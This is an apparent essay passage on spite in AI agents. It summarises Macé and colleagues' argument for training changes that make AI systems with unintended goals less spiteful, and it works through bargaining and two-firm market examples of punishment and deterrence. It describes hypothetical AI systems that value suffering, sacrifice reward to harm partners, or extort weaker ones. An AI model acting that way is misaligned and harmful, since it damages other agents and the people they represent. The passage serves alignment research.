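Macé and colleagues argue for reducing spite because of its effect on bargaining. Suppose two agents can split 10 equally, and a conflict would leave each with 3. One considers demanding 7, which will cause a conflict if the other refuses. A selfish agent takes the risk if the chance of refusal is below 50%. With α = 0.5, the agent subtracts half the other's payoff from its own, so an equal split is worth 2.5 to it, a conflict 1.5 and a successful demand 5.5. It now takes the risk if the chance of refusal is below 75%, because relative to an equal split it loses 1 instead of 2 in a conflict and gains 3 instead of 2 from a successful demand.

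A spiteful system might also cause suffering because it values suffering. Since developers may fail to give powerful AI systems the goals they intend, Macé and colleagues think it is worth looking for changes to training that take little effort and would make even a system with unintended goals less likely to be spiteful.

The main objection is that other agents may offer worse deals to an AI they see as less spiteful. If this AI shares human values to some extent and its competitors don't, the people it represents will lose out. In the two-firm market, for example, a firm that visibly gives up an α of 1/3 earns less because its rival expands.

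Macé and colleagues reply that other agents would probably react too little for this to matter much. Those agents may not know what shaped the AI's preferences, or they may have committed to a strategy beforehand. In the market, a firm that gives up its spite without its rival noticing earns more than before.

This reply also weakens part of the case for intervening, because training is less likely to favour spite as a commitment if rivals can't see it. But ranking and human examples could still produce spite.

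Their second reply is that reducing spite is most likely to make a difference in systems whose goals have already gone wrong, and it matters less to people if someone exploits those systems. Overall, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

Piche and colleagues' results bear on the objection only indirectly, because their easily exploited agents were unconditionally generous, not merely free of spite. A selfish agent can still refuse a bad deal or retaliate when doing so benefits it. Macé and colleagues want to keep this ability, since agents sometimes need to punish others for failing to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues argue that carefully calibrated punishment would serve this purpose better than vengefulness.

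In the market, if both firms produce 3, each earns 18. A firm that moves to 4 earns 20 in that round. If the other answers with 5 for one round, the first firm earns at most 12.25 in that round, so it gets at most 32.25 over the two rounds instead of 36. Answering with 6 would also deter it, but would destroy more profit. Training doesn't correct an excessive threat, such as producing 6 forever, while nobody deviates. A developer would therefore have to force a deviation and penalise any punishment that continued after the rival had backed down.

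Agents may also learn to deter one another without a special reward for it. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents trained against a varied mix of partners learned to adapt to each one during play. This left them open to pressure, and because the pressure went both ways, they came to cooperate. Such agents can still punish, and they may use that ability to extort weaker partners. To test whether they are spiteful, an experimenter could pair them with partners that can't respond and see whether they still give up reward to harm them.
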